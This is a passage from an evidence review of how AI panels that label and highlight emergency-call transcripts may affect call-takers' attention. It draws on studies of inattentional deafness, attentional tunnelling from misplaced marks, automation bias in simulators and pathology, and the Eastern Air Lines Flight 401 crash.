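The difference between the landings is far larger than the difference between working with and without an AI panel. Windshear is frightening and demands quick control movements as well as attention to instruments. Pilots may have other reasons for not reacting to an alarm. *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* mentions distrust after false alarms, and stress that leads pilots to silence a noise without working out what it means.

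In *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness*, Callan, Gateau and colleagues (2018) measured how often pilots missed sounds while flying a real aeroplane. Thirteen pilots pressed a button whenever they heard one of two short chirps, about 180 times in an hour-long flight, while an instructor gave them simulated engine failures and hard-to-find airstrips. They detected 62% of the target chirps on average, with individuals ranging from 35% to 84%. Misses tended to occur during more demanding manoeuvres.

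The average miss rate of 38% is probably somewhat too high. Callan and colleagues counted responses slower than two seconds as misses, and their reasons for excluding pilots included having too few misses to analyse. The pilots' estimates of their own success rates were off by 13 percentage points on average, so asking call-takers how much they miss would be a poor way to measure it.

A task closer to call-taking suggests that how hard people have to think may matter more than how crowded the screen is. In *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, 20 people guided one or two aircraft in a simplified air traffic control task while responding to notifications about either 7 or 21 other aircraft. They also had to report certain tones and ignore others. They failed to report 29% of the target tones when guiding one aircraft, and up to 46% when guiding two. The number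 of other aircraft on the screen did not affect how many target tones they failed to report.

This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of perceptual load theory, though 21 aircraft may have required less fine discrimination than a K beside an X. If the same pattern holds for call-takers, the word "Fall" could interfere with listening mainly when the call-taker has to decide whether to believe it, and a less cluttered panel wouldn't remove the need to decide.

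### Missing a voice while following another

In all of these experiments the important sound was a tone, a chirp or an alarm. Calls are mostly speech, and people can miss some of what is said even without a screen. In *Gorillas we have missed*, Dalton and Fraenkel played people a 69-second recording of four characters getting ready for a party. Two women wrapped a present and chatted while two men prepared food. Halfway through, another man walked through the scene repeating "I'm a gorilla" for 19 seconds.

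Of the 20 people asked to follow the women's conversation, 70% failed to report the gorilla, compared with 10% of the 20 asked to follow the men's. All of them noticed him when they listened again for anything unusual, though the researchers had excluded one person who didn't. In a second experiment, the gorilla passed through the women's side of the scene, and 55% of those following the women still missed him.

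Listeners had plenty of time to notice the gorilla, so a call-taker may miss a gasp even if it is repeated. The experiment is most like a call in which a second voice can be heard behind the caller's. A call-taker following a frightened wife could plausibly fail to register a man speaking in the next room. But the listeners were mostly young volunteers with no reason to care about background sounds, whereas a call-taker knows that they can matter. The recording also placed each voice at a different point around the listener's head, which telephone audio doesn't do.

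The screen stayed blank while the scene played, so the study doesn't show whether reading makes this worse. But people who are watching something may miss even a strange sound. *Does working memory capacity predict cross modally induced failures of awareness* (Kreitz, 2015) describes an experiment in which people counted basketball passes on video. A woman walked in and scratched her nails down a chalkboard, and 59% of participants neither saw nor heard her.

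For *When less is heard than meets the ear*, Fenn, Shintel and colleagues (2011) phoned people and secretly switched to another speaker partway through the conversation. People rarely noticed unless the researchers had told them to listen for a change. They did notice big differences. *The Psychologist* reports that 11 of 12 people noticed when a woman's voice became a man's.

Of these experiments, Fenn and colleagues' is the most like an emergency call in how it sounds and in requiring the listener to answer. The explanation for its result seems to be that people listening for the message don't keep close track of the voice. A call-taker who needs an address is also listening for the message, and she could miss a caller's voice becoming strained or slurred. But she has a reason to monitor the caller's condition, and Fenn and colleagues found that having a reason to listen for changes helped.

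### What call-takers miss without AI

Most of the cues a call-taker might miss would be poorly captured in a transcript. The right-hand column below is a judgement about a system that works only from text.

| Caller cue | What it may mean | What the panel would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| Gasping or noisy breathing | The heart may have stopped | Nothing |
| Whispering | The caller may be hiding | Missing or wrong words |
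| Silence | The caller has collapsed or can't safely speak | A gap, if anything |
| Tone of voice | Fear, confusion or coercion | The words without the tone |
| Background voices | Another witness or a threat | Fragments mixed with the caller's words |
| Information given out of turn | A symptom that the questions haven't reached | The words, which stay on the screen |

Recordings show how call-takers lose the kind of information in the last row. *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls* (Kirby, Voss and colleagues, 2024) examined 38 calls to an ambulance service in south-west England. In every case, the patient was alive when the call began, but their heart stopped before they reached hospital. The service's call-takers begin with quick questions about whether the patient is breathing and awake. In half of the calls, the caller tried to explain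 what had happened while the call-taker was still asking these questions.

In one call, the call-taker asked whether the patient was breathing normally. The caller hesitated for more than half a second, said "yes", then "well", and began to explain that the woman had been ill in bed all week and had just fallen off the toilet. The call-taker cut in to ask whether the patient was awake. The caller said she was, then added "but", and the call-taker asked about serious bleeding before the caller could finish. The hesitation and the "but" suggested that something was wrong. The call went into the second-highest urgency category, and the questions about breathing might never have come up again.

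Another call-taker in the same recordings noticed a hesitant answer about breathing and asked the caller to confirm it, so call-takers can notice such cues even when following a script. But a script makes them more likely to miss the cues, because they are waiting for a yes or no and have another question to ask.

Callers offered their reason early in half of the calls, and some of that information got through, so half is not the rate at which call-takers miss information. Kirby and colleagues chose 20 of their initial 50 calls for particular features, such as a change in priority, and every patient later had a cardiac arrest. They left out five calls in which the patient may already have been gasping, so we can learn little from the study about the cue in the invented call.

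In *All sorts of colours of emotions*, Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 call-takers from seven UK ambulance services. One described hearing a patient gasping in the background while the caller insisted that the patient was breathing. Some said they could recognise gasping by ear. A call-taker with a year's experience said that callers easily persuade new staff, and that audits had found she had missed gasping herself.

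Her case is good evidence that call-takers miss audible gasping even when no AI is involved. It doesn't show whether she never noticed the sound or heard it but believed the caller. Interviews are also likely to undercount unnoticed sounds, because a call-taker can't report a sound she didn't notice unless someone plays it back to her.

Sometimes a call-taker picks up a cue but can't use it. *Identifying patients at imminent risk of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Kirby, Voss and Benger, 2023) reports interviews with 12 ambulance control-room staff, all of whom said they had sensed that certain patients were about to deteriorate. Some thought this sense came from how scared the caller sounded. But the staff found it hard to put into words, and the protocol didn't allow for it. They could lose marks in an audit for departing from the script, and those marks affected promotion and overtime.

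Other cues never reach the call-taker in a usable form. Møller, Jensen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 11 Copenhagen dispatchers for *Medical dispatchers' perception of the interaction with the caller during emergency calls*. The dispatchers said they got better information from patients than from relatives or bystanders, and found it harder to assess a patient when the caller was some distance away from the patient. For *Supporting Callers' Needs in Crisis*, Zhang, Bhadani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 253 people who had called 911 about a medical emergency. Of these, 78 said they had trouble explaining the emergency and 41 said the call-taker didn't understand it. Most respondents were well educated, fluent in English and calling about themselves, so the survey may understate the difficulty of calling about someone who can't speak.

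None of these studies measures how often call-takers miss particular cues. Malta Hansen, Juul Grabmayr and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization of Dispatcher Assisted (DA)-recognition of OHCA*, reviewed 60 papers on how dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest and concluded that the main challenge is working out whether the patient is breathing normally. Their summary gives no rate for missed gasping, and they ask for more research on recognising it. Rates for missed whispering, silence or background voices would be even harder to establish, because someone would have to listen to many calls to find examples.

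A centre can't tell how many missed cues an AI panel adds unless it knows how many call-takers miss without one. As an invented example, suppose call-takers miss gasping on 20% of the calls where it is audible, and a panel raises this to 25%. A trial would need roughly 1,100 such calls with the panel and 1,100 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A centre that only reviewed its failures after installing a panel would find missed gasps, but a review before installation would have found some too.

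### Doctors at a screen and listeners with a transcript

Doctors are a useful comparison because they have been typing and reading during conversations for decades. Margalit, Roter and colleagues analysed videos of primary-care visits in Israel for *Electronic medical record use and physician–patient communication* (2006). Doctors who spent more time looking at the screen asked fewer questions about patients' lives and feelings and responded less to emotion.

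This fits the idea that screens draw attention away from emotional cues, but it is a correlation. A visit about test results may need more time at the screen and less talk about feelings. Patients can also see the doctor look away and may stop confiding. A caller can't see where the call-taker is looking, so that part of the effect wouldn't carry over to the telephone.

Even when a transcript doesn't keep people from listening, it can change what they think they hear. In *Interpretation of a crisis call* (2011), Fraser, Stevenson and Marks used a real emergency call from a New Zealand murder case, containing a disputed, indistinct phrase. Suggesting a wording to listeners changed what they heard, and the impression tended to persist.

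For a call-taker, the danger is a transcription error such as "now breathing" for "not breathing". On a poor line, the text could lead her to hear the wrong word and believe she had heard it for herself. Listening more carefully might not help, because she would already be attending to the right part of the speech. If the audio is clear, the text should influence what she hears much less. On a live call, the text appears slightly after the speech, so it might alter her memory of the words more than her first impression of them. Unlike Fraser and colleagues' listeners, she can ask the caller to repeat the words.

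### Whether automatic transcription frees attention

Call-takers already type while they listen, and an AI panel might do that typing for them. Marcos, an executive at Motorola Solutions, which sells such software, says that dispatchers spend nearly half their shifts on manual data entry and forms. He argues that taking away the keyboard would let them hear a slight wheeze, a telling background noise or the forced tone of someone speaking under threat.

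Multiple resource theory partly supports this argument. A call-taker who types a summary has to choose words while listening to the caller's, so removing that task should free verbal capacity. The tunnel display in Iani and Wickens's experiment may similarly have freed capacity that helped pilots notice the storm.

How much automatic note-taking helps depends on what the call-taker does instead of typing. If she glances at the finished notes after the caller has given the address, she probably benefits. If she reads the transcript continuously to check for errors, she has replaced one verbal task with another that keeps her eyes on the screen. Experienced typists can type without looking at their fingers or thinking much about them, so they may benefit less than new staff. Writing down what a caller says also requires listening to it, whereas a call-taker who trusts the software to catch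 the details might listen less closely.

Marcos refers to research on typing and working memory and to training standards on multitasking, but he cites no trial in which automatic transcription helped call-takers notice more, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one. A simulator study could test this fairly cheaply by giving call-takers the same recorded emergencies under three conditions: typing their own notes, receiving automatic notes after the call, and watching a live transcript. Some of the recordings would contain gasping or a second voice. Comparing the first two conditions would measure what call-takers gain from not typing, and comparing the last two would measure what they lose by having text to read while the caller is still talking.

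## What people overlook when automation highlights the wrong place

Highlighting in a live transcript draws the call-taker's attention to particular words. This saves her time when the software picks the right word, but she may stop looking too soon if it picks the wrong one, or picks a right one and leaves something more important unmarked. Researchers have studied this problem for about three decades, mostly by having people search pictures for hidden objects.

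### How a cueing experiment works

Wolfe, Kosovicheva and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of temporal and spatiotemporal cues on detection of dynamic road hazards*, describe the basic experiment, which comes from the psychologist Michael Posner. A person looks at the centre of a screen with a box on either side. A signal draws attention to one box, and then a target appears in that box or the other. Compared with no signal, people respond about 25 milliseconds faster if the target is in the signalled box and about 25 milliseconds slower if it isn't.

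Applied versions replace the boxes with something like an X-ray or a landscape:

1. A person searches a series of images for targets, such as tumours or tanks.
2. On some images, a mark such as an arrow or a box points to a suspected target. The experimenter usually decides in advance how often it will be right.
3. The experimenter compares how people do with right marks, wrong marks and no marks.
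4. In some experiments, a second target is also present and never gets a mark.

Psychologists call these marks cues, but "mark" avoids confusion with caller cues. Cue validity is the share of marks that point to the right thing. The comparisons give three quantities:

- The benefit of a right mark is how much faster or more often people find a target with the mark than without it.
- The cost of a wrong mark is how many more mistakes people make when the mark is on something harmless than when there is no mark. They may accept the harmless thing as a target, or overlook a real target elsewhere.
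- The cost to unmarked targets is how much more often people miss a second target when a mark correctly points to something else.

The last problem can occur even when the mark is correct. In the invented call, the display correctly marks "Fall" but does not mark the gasping, which is also a target.

Wolfe and colleagues tested marks on dashcam clips of near-collisions, which are more realistic than boxes. They showed the clips to 100 people and asked them to press a key for the side the hazard was on. In one set of clips, a red ring appeared for a sixth of a second as the hazard began. The ring was on the hazard only half of the time, and otherwise on a harmless object on the other side.

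People chose the correct side 87.1% of the time with no ring, 88.2% with a ring in the correct place and 76.1% with a ring in the wrong place. A correctly placed ring made them 63 milliseconds faster but hardly more accurate, while a misplaced one lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points. They would have been more accurate if they had ignored the ring. That may be hard, since earlier experiments found that people struggle to ignore a flash in the corner of the eye even when told to.

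### Marked tanks and an unmarked nuclear device

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, measured how much marking some targets impaired detection of unmarked ones. Eight military personnel and eight civilians wore glasses that simulated a helmet display and searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain projected on the walls of a room. An arrow on the display pointed to every tank, half of the mines and none of the soldiers.

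On one trial in ten, a nuclear device also appeared within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. No arrow ever pointed to it. The researchers made it more visible against the terrain than the other targets and told participants that reporting it took priority.

Participants found mines marked by an arrow much faster than unmarked ones, and just as reliably. But they found the nuclear device 53% of the time when it was near a marked tank, compared with 72% when it was near an unmarked soldier. They missed it 28% of the time even with no arrow nearby, and the arrow seems to have raised that by 19 percentage points.

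It isn't clear that the arrow caused attention tunnelling. Participants reported only one object per trial and found the marked tanks faster than the soldiers, so they may have had less time to come across the device. Some of the difference could also be due to the tanks themselves, because every tank had an arrow and no soldier did. A call-taker may likewise send the response and move on as soon as she has a plausible category, which would be about as bad as staring at the panel.

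Yeh and Wickens followed this up in *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), in which 16 military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft while searching for targets. The marks were right either every time or 75% of the time. As before, they helped people find expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller when the marks were less reliable. Yeh's *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000) reported the same pattern, though the two publications may describe overlapping experiments.

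People apparently search less widely when they have good reason to trust the marks. This is sensible, but it means improving the software could make unmarked targets easier to miss.

More recent evidence that people miss unmarked targets is weaker. In *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, Warden (2024) ran three experiments using a desktop display, an augmented-reality headset and virtual reality. People searched for a routine target, which was sometimes marked, and a less expected but more important one, which was never marked. Marks made the searches more efficient, but people tended to follow incorrect ones. Warden found only a trend towards people missing the more important target.

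### Faulty chocolate bars

The most detailed evidence on wrong marks comes from *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023), which reports two experiments with 30 people each, set in a simulated chocolate factory. Participants looked at photographs of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars and had up to five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty. Before each photograph, a message showed the verdict of a supposed AI system. In half of the trials with AI support, a red box also marked the place where the AI had supposedly found the fault. Such highlighting is a common form of explainable AI, which aims to let people check why a system reached its verdict.

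The researchers made up the AI's verdicts and placed the boxes by hand, so they controlled every error. In the most interesting cases, the AI correctly judged the chocolate faulty, but the box was around an intact bar. Overall, 70% of the verdicts and 70% of the boxes were correct.

The table gives the share of faulty moulds that people wrongly passed as okay after the AI had correctly called them faulty.

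| | Verdict only | Verdict and box |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, box in the right place | 19.3% | 5.0% |
| Experiment 1, box in the wrong place | 17.2% | 27.4% |
| Experiment 2, box in the right place | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Experiment 2, box in the wrong place | 29.3% | 54.1% |

The two "verdict only" figures in each experiment are about the same, as expected, because both come from matching moulds with no box.

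In the second experiment, a wrongly placed box led people to pass more than half of the faulty moulds. They could have avoided all of these errors by trusting the AI's verdict. Many seem to have checked the box, found an intact bar, and concluded that the AI was wrong about the whole mould. This shortcut works well when the mould has no fault anywhere, and in those cases people with a box answered a second faster and made no more mistakes.

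Eye tracking supports this explanation. In the second experiment, people spent 1.6 seconds looking at the rest of the mould when the box was in the wrong place, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the actual fault in 54% of trials with a wrongly placed box and 75% with no box. With the wrongly placed box, they missed the fault in 54% of trials but failed to look at it in only 46%, so in at least 8% they looked at it and still passed the mould. Most of the harm therefore seems to have come from not looking, and a smaller part from looking without noticing the flaw or from deciding that it didn't count.

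A few people hardly searched beyond the box, a few searched thoroughly, and most were in between. The average is therefore a poor guide to how a particular person would respond, and the same is probably true of call-takers.

### Following an arrow to the wrong object

The chocolate study used one kind of mark, while Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) compared three in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*. Fifty-six psychology students wore augmented-reality headsets and searched a room for one of 48 objects made from toy blocks. They studied a picture of the target for five seconds before searching. In the aided trials, they then saw an arrow pointing to the target, a small map showing its position, or an icon that kept its picture in view.

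For half of the students, the marks were always right. The others knew the marks might be unreliable. On 17% of their trials, a similar object replaced the target, and the arrow and the map pointed to that object. The correct response was to say the target wasn't there.

When the marks were right, students were fastest and most accurate with the arrow. They chose correctly 89% of the time with it, compared with 80% with the icon. On the trials with a substitute object, accuracy dropped to 13% with the arrow and 43% with the icon. The map did about as badly as the arrow. Students slowed down on these trials, so some probably doubted the object before selecting it.

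Warden and colleagues conclude that the arrow was so compelling that people followed it without checking. This is hard to be sure of because the comparison wasn't quite even. Students with the icon still had a correct picture of the target in front of them, while those with the arrow had to compare the object with their memory of the picture, so forgetting may explain some of their poor performance. Each student also had only two such trials with each type of mark.

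Unlike the chocolate study, this experiment had no target elsewhere for participants to overlook, so the errors are closer to automation bias than to tunnelling.

### Marks on medical images

Radiologists use similar marks, which computer-aided detection software places on suspicious areas of a mammogram or other image for them to inspect. There is a good case for this software because people tend to miss rare targets, and *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* notes that cancers typically appear in fewer than 1% of cases. *The message matters* cites an estimate that initial screening misses 20–40% of cancers.

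Müller and colleagues describe a 2004 mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, in which marks on healthy tissue led readers to conclude that a patient was free of cancer when there was a tumour elsewhere in the image. They also cite studies, including one from 2013 by Dixon and colleagues on endoscopic surgery, as evidence that people found marked targets more accurately but missed more unmarked ones.

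Such misses aren't necessarily inattentional blindness. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, reviewed 14 papers on the subject, including work on augmented reality in surgery, and concluded that most don't clearly demonstrate it. To demonstrate it, a study has to present something people have no reason to expect, so it can usually test each person only once. Missing the nuclear device doesn't meet this standard either, because participants knew to look for it.

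The remedy could depend on whether call-takers are missing cues they know to listen for or cues they don't expect. Hults and colleagues point out that tests of attention and memory predict how well people divide their attention, but barely predict who will notice something unexpected. Selecting staff by such tests might therefore help with familiar cues but do little for unexpected ones.

Eye-tracking studies disagree about whether automated marks on an image make radiologists search less. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues in which readers with AI support looked longer at the lesions and looked at less of the breast. They were also more accurate overall.

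In a pilot study by Matsumoto and colleagues, three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected lesions. When the box was right, they reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image, and their gaze covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. All three also made fewer mistakes on these images. The researchers describe this as finding the lesion fast and then verifying it thoroughly.

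The order of the sessions could explain some of this. All three radiologists read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so they may have been slower and more careful in the first session because the task was new. The eye-movement analysis also covered only images with correct boxes, so it can't show whether people searched less when a box was wrong.

Only 12 images had a lesion without a box and no wrong box elsewhere, which is too few to draw a firm conclusion. One radiologist found eight of these lesions in the session without boxes but only two in the session with them. The other two radiologists found slightly more in the session with boxes. The first radiologist had also accepted nearly every correct box, which suggests that he or she relied on the software much more than the others did.

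### Why the most helpful marks can do the most harm

A simple model of search shows where the danger comes from. If a person checks objects one at a time until she finds the target, the average search time is roughly

search time = a + nT/2

where *n* is the number of objects, *T* is the time needed to check each one, and *a* is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. The division by 2 is there because, on average, she finds the target halfway through. With a precise mark, she checks one object, and the time falls to a + T.

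Warden and colleagues estimated *T* at about 0.4 seconds. Leaving out *a*, a search through 48 objects takes 48 × 0.4 ÷ 2 = 9.6 seconds without a mark and 0.4 seconds with one. The mark saves 9.2 seconds that the person would have spent looking at other objects. If one of those objects is important, she has lost her chance to see it. A vaguer mark saves less time because she still has to do more of the search herself.

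Trust adds to this. People have less reason to check a mark they have learned is nearly always right, as the results with 75% and 100% reliable marks suggest.

The chocolate experiments fit this account. The second experiment used only the hardest type of fault, and both the benefit of a correct box and the harm from an incorrect one were more than twice as large as in the first. Müller and colleagues also cite a 1993 radiology study by Krupinski and colleagues. In that study, a full circle around a suspected tumour helped people find targets inside it more than a dashed circle did, but made them worse at finding targets outside it.

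### What happens as the marks become more accurate

The second chocolate experiment can show how the benefit and cost add up. A right box reduced errors on faulty moulds by 30.8 percentage points, and a wrong one increased them by 24.8. If *v* is the share of boxes in the right place, the number of extra faults caught per 100 faulty moulds is

net gain = 30.8v − 24.8(1 − v)

This is zero when v = 24.8 ÷ (30.8 + 24.8), or about 45%. Above that, the boxes do more good than harm.

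The penalty for a wrong box would probably grow as boxes became more accurate, because people would trust them more. The last column of the table therefore assumes the worst case, in which people miss the fault every time the box is wrong. This raises the penalty from 24.8 to 70.7 points.

| Boxes in the right place | Net gain at the measured cost | Net gain in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | −20 |
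| 82% (the actual share) | 21 | 13 |
| 95% | 28 | 26 |
| 99% | 30 | 30 |

Even in the worst case, the boxes are clearly worth having at 95%. Better software would almost certainly reduce the total number of missed faults in this task, although people might miss faults more often than before on the few moulds with a wrong box.

That could still do more harm than good if those few cases matter more. If missing a fault because of a wrong box did ten times as much harm as missing one for lack of a right box, the boxes would need to be right about 89% of the time to break even, given the measured effects. Something similar could happen on emergency calls if software marks ordinary problems well but rare, deadly ones poorly.

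The break-even point also depends on how well people do without marks. For the dashcam clips, the same calculation gives about 91%, because people were already good at spotting the hazards and a correctly placed ring improved their accuracy by only 1.1 points. Such a small benefit makes the figure very rough, but the contrast with 45% is still informative. Müller and colleagues cite a similar finding in mammography, where marks helped weaker readers but made stronger ones worse. An AI panel might help a new call-taker and hinder an experienced one.

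Recent studies don't show whether current AI systems follow this pattern. The newest here are Warden's three experiments and a pilot by Matsumoto and colleagues, which used hand-made boxes that were 80% accurate. If a system is right 99% of the time, researchers need thousands of cases to see how people respond to its errors, which is one reason they simulate less accurate systems.

### From pictures to calls

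A highlighted keyword, unlike a box on a photograph, saves little searching, because the call-taker has usually just heard the word and the transcript on her screen may be only a few lines long. Its benefit may therefore be small, and by the reasoning above it would need to be right very often to be worth having. It could help much more when she has misheard a word or when the caller has mentioned something important in the middle of a long story.

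The eye-movement results don't apply directly to call-taking either. People in the chocolate study missed faults mainly because they never looked at them, but a call-taker can hear a caller gasping without looking at anything.

Stopping too soon seems the mistake most likely to carry over. A call-taker who sees "Fall" and finds that it matches what the caller said has confirmed the label, just as participants confirmed the tank, but she still doesn't know whether there is a more serious problem. She may also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct alert for cardiac arrest because the panel highlights an irrelevant word as the reason, as people dismissed correct verdicts about the chocolate.

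An alert could also indicate when to pay attention without suggesting what to find. Wolfe and colleagues tested this with a red bar that flashed at the bottom of the video as the hazard began. It made people 61 milliseconds faster, a gain similar to that from a correctly placed ring, with no significant loss of accuracy. The bar always appeared at the right moment, though, so the experiment doesn't show how much a badly timed one would hurt performance.

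Most of these participants were students or other volunteers with no experience of the task. Training may make people less likely to miss things. Hults and colleagues describe a simulated traffic stop in which 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard. The rate was lower among experienced officers but still high, at 33%.

Knowing what to look for can also greatly reduce what people miss. In a brain-scan study described by Hults and colleagues, radiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients, while those told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in about 55 of the 60. The routine question about breathing would similarly give the call-taker something specific to listen for, whatever word the panel highlights.

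## How an AI label affects the explanations a call-taker considers

Unlike a highlighted word, which shows the call-taker where to look, a label such as "Fall" suggests an explanation for the call. Even if she turns away from the panel and listens carefully, she may interpret everything she hears as part of a fall.

### From the label to the dispatch form

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first information received. In the invented call, "Fall" appears before the call-taker has asked any questions, so a fall becomes her starting point. The caller's opening words would have had much the same effect without a panel, but the panel adds the appearance of a second opinion. The software derived its label from those same words, so its agreement with the caller is very weak evidence that nothing worse has happened.

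The next step is selective testing, which means choosing questions that suit the explanation one already has. With a fall in mind, "Can he get up?" is a natural question. The trouble is that "no" fits a broken hip nearly as well as a stopped heart. How much an answer should change her mind depends on how much likelier it is under one explanation than the other:

new odds of cardiac arrest = old odds × (chance of this answer in a cardiac arrest ÷ chance of this answer in an ordinary fall)

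Suppose the call-taker thinks there is a 10% chance that the patient is in cardiac arrest and a 90% chance that he has had an ordinary fall. She asks whether he can get up, and the caller says no. If nobody in cardiac arrest can get up, and 60% of people who have had an ordinary fall can't either, this answer raises the chance of cardiac arrest only to 16%. Suppose she asks about his breathing instead, and the caller describes slow gasps. If callers describe this in 80% of cardiac arrests and 5% of ordinary falls, the chance rises to 64%. These figures are invented, but asking about breathing is in fact a better way to tell cardiac arrest from a fall than asking whether the patient can get up.

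The label can also affect how the call-taker interprets an answer. If the caller says her husband is "making a noise", a call-taker who is thinking of a fall may assume he is groaning in pain, while one who is thinking of cardiac arrest would ask what the noise sounds like.

Early closure means stopping the search for other causes once one explanation seems good enough. After the call-taker enters "Fall", the remaining questions may be about bleeding and broken bones, and the answers are unlikely to point to a heart problem.

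### Wrong advice and missing alerts

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that measured both kinds of automation bias: acting on wrong advice and missing unflagged events. She ran the experiment with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, according to Aviation Today (2000).

Eighty students used a basic flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

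Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%). This last result has no comparison group because the other students didn't receive the aid's instructions.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% on average when it was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

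The aid still did more good than harm. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others.

Skitka also wanted to know whether people follow wrong advice because they don't check it, or because they check it and trust the computer more. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing, and asked which engine they would shut down. The students made this choice 18 times, as the stated reliabilities of the computer and the gauges varied.

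The students showed no overall preference for the computer over the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to 1 (always following the computer), their average was 0.01, and in a version about a car it was −0.01. When the two sources disagreed, students generally followed the more reliable one. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably failed to check the gauges.

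The bias disappeared when both sources were equally easy to see, which supports the idea that prominence matters. But the written scenario also removed the time pressure and the joystick and spelled out how reliable each source was, and any of these changes could explain the result.

### Checking a label without taking in the answer

In research on automation, complacency means monitoring a system too little because it usually works. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias both occur because people withdraw attention from the information that would reveal an error. Someone might never look at a gauge, or might look without taking in the reading.

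Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found signs of both. They had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, 42 of the students received a diagnosis from an automated aid. To check it, they had to click on a tank, flow meter or graph, which then showed its reading for ten seconds, so the researchers knew which readings each student had opened.

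When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis after a run of correct ones, 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to recognize that the diagnosis was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Students who caught the error slowed down sharply, presumably because they noticed that something didn't fit.

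In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after a wrong diagnosis from the aid and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven had followed the diagnosis, six of them without checking everything. Of the five who had checked everything, four couldn't correctly recall what they had looked at. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as the diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one student knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway.

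Five students are too few to show how common this is, and some may have noticed the reading but later misremembered it. But 73 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis could recall the readings, so the questions weren't too hard.

A call-taker could make the same mistake while following the protocol. She asks whether the husband is breathing normally, hears "yes, well", and enters "yes". A reviewer would see that she had asked the right question. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, some of what looks like too much trust in a label is attention tunnelling, and tunnelling and automation bias are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest.

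Seeing the aid fail seems to make people less likely to follow its later errors. Of the 44 students who had already seen it fail once, two followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who hadn't.

### Pathologists and a working AI system

These studies used students and staged errors, whereas Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts with a working AI system. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with the system's predictions shown. In each session, they had a time limit on half of the images. About half of the AI's predictions were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors.

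The experts were more accurate overall with AI. But in about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert moved from the correct side of a clinically important threshold to the wrong side after seeing a wrong prediction. This figure isn't comparable with Skitka's 65%, because it is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of these reversals may have been ordinary inconsistency.

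To measure anchoring, the researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted average, roughly:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own first estimate + w × AI prediction

If an expert first estimated 20%, the AI predicted 40% and the expert settled on 30%, *w* would be 0.5. The AI's predictions had nearly as much influence as the experts' own first estimates. Time pressure increased the AI's influence, although the experts' first estimates still counted slightly more. It didn't make the harmful reversals more frequent, but it did make the resulting estimates less accurate.

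Giving advice about half the weight isn't necessarily a bias, since averaging is sensible when the advice is independent and about as good as one's own judgement. A call-taker can't average, because there is no category halfway between "Fall" and "cardiac arrest". If a wrong label pulls her only a little, it may not change the category she chooses, but if it pulls her far enough to make her switch, she gets the whole category wrong.

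More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. New call-takers may therefore be more likely to follow a label.

### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, a jet approaching Miami lowered its wheels, but the light that confirms the nose wheel is down did not come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet and set the autopilot to hold that height. While the pilots worked on the light fitting, the flight engineer went below to look at the wheel. The autopilot stopped holding the height, probably because someone had nudged the controls, and the aircraft began a slow descent over the Everglades. A chime sounded in the cockpit, but nobody responded. The crash killed 101 people.

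US accident investigators found that the wheel had been down all along and that the bulbs had burned out. They blamed the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes.

The accident proves that a trained crew can become so absorbed in one indication that they miss a fatal change shown on working instruments. It doesn't show how often this happens, because accident reports leave out crews who were just as absorbed but landed safely. It also doesn't isolate the cause. The pilots may have neglected the altimeter because they were focused on the light or because they trusted the autopilot, and they had no view of the ground to warn them.

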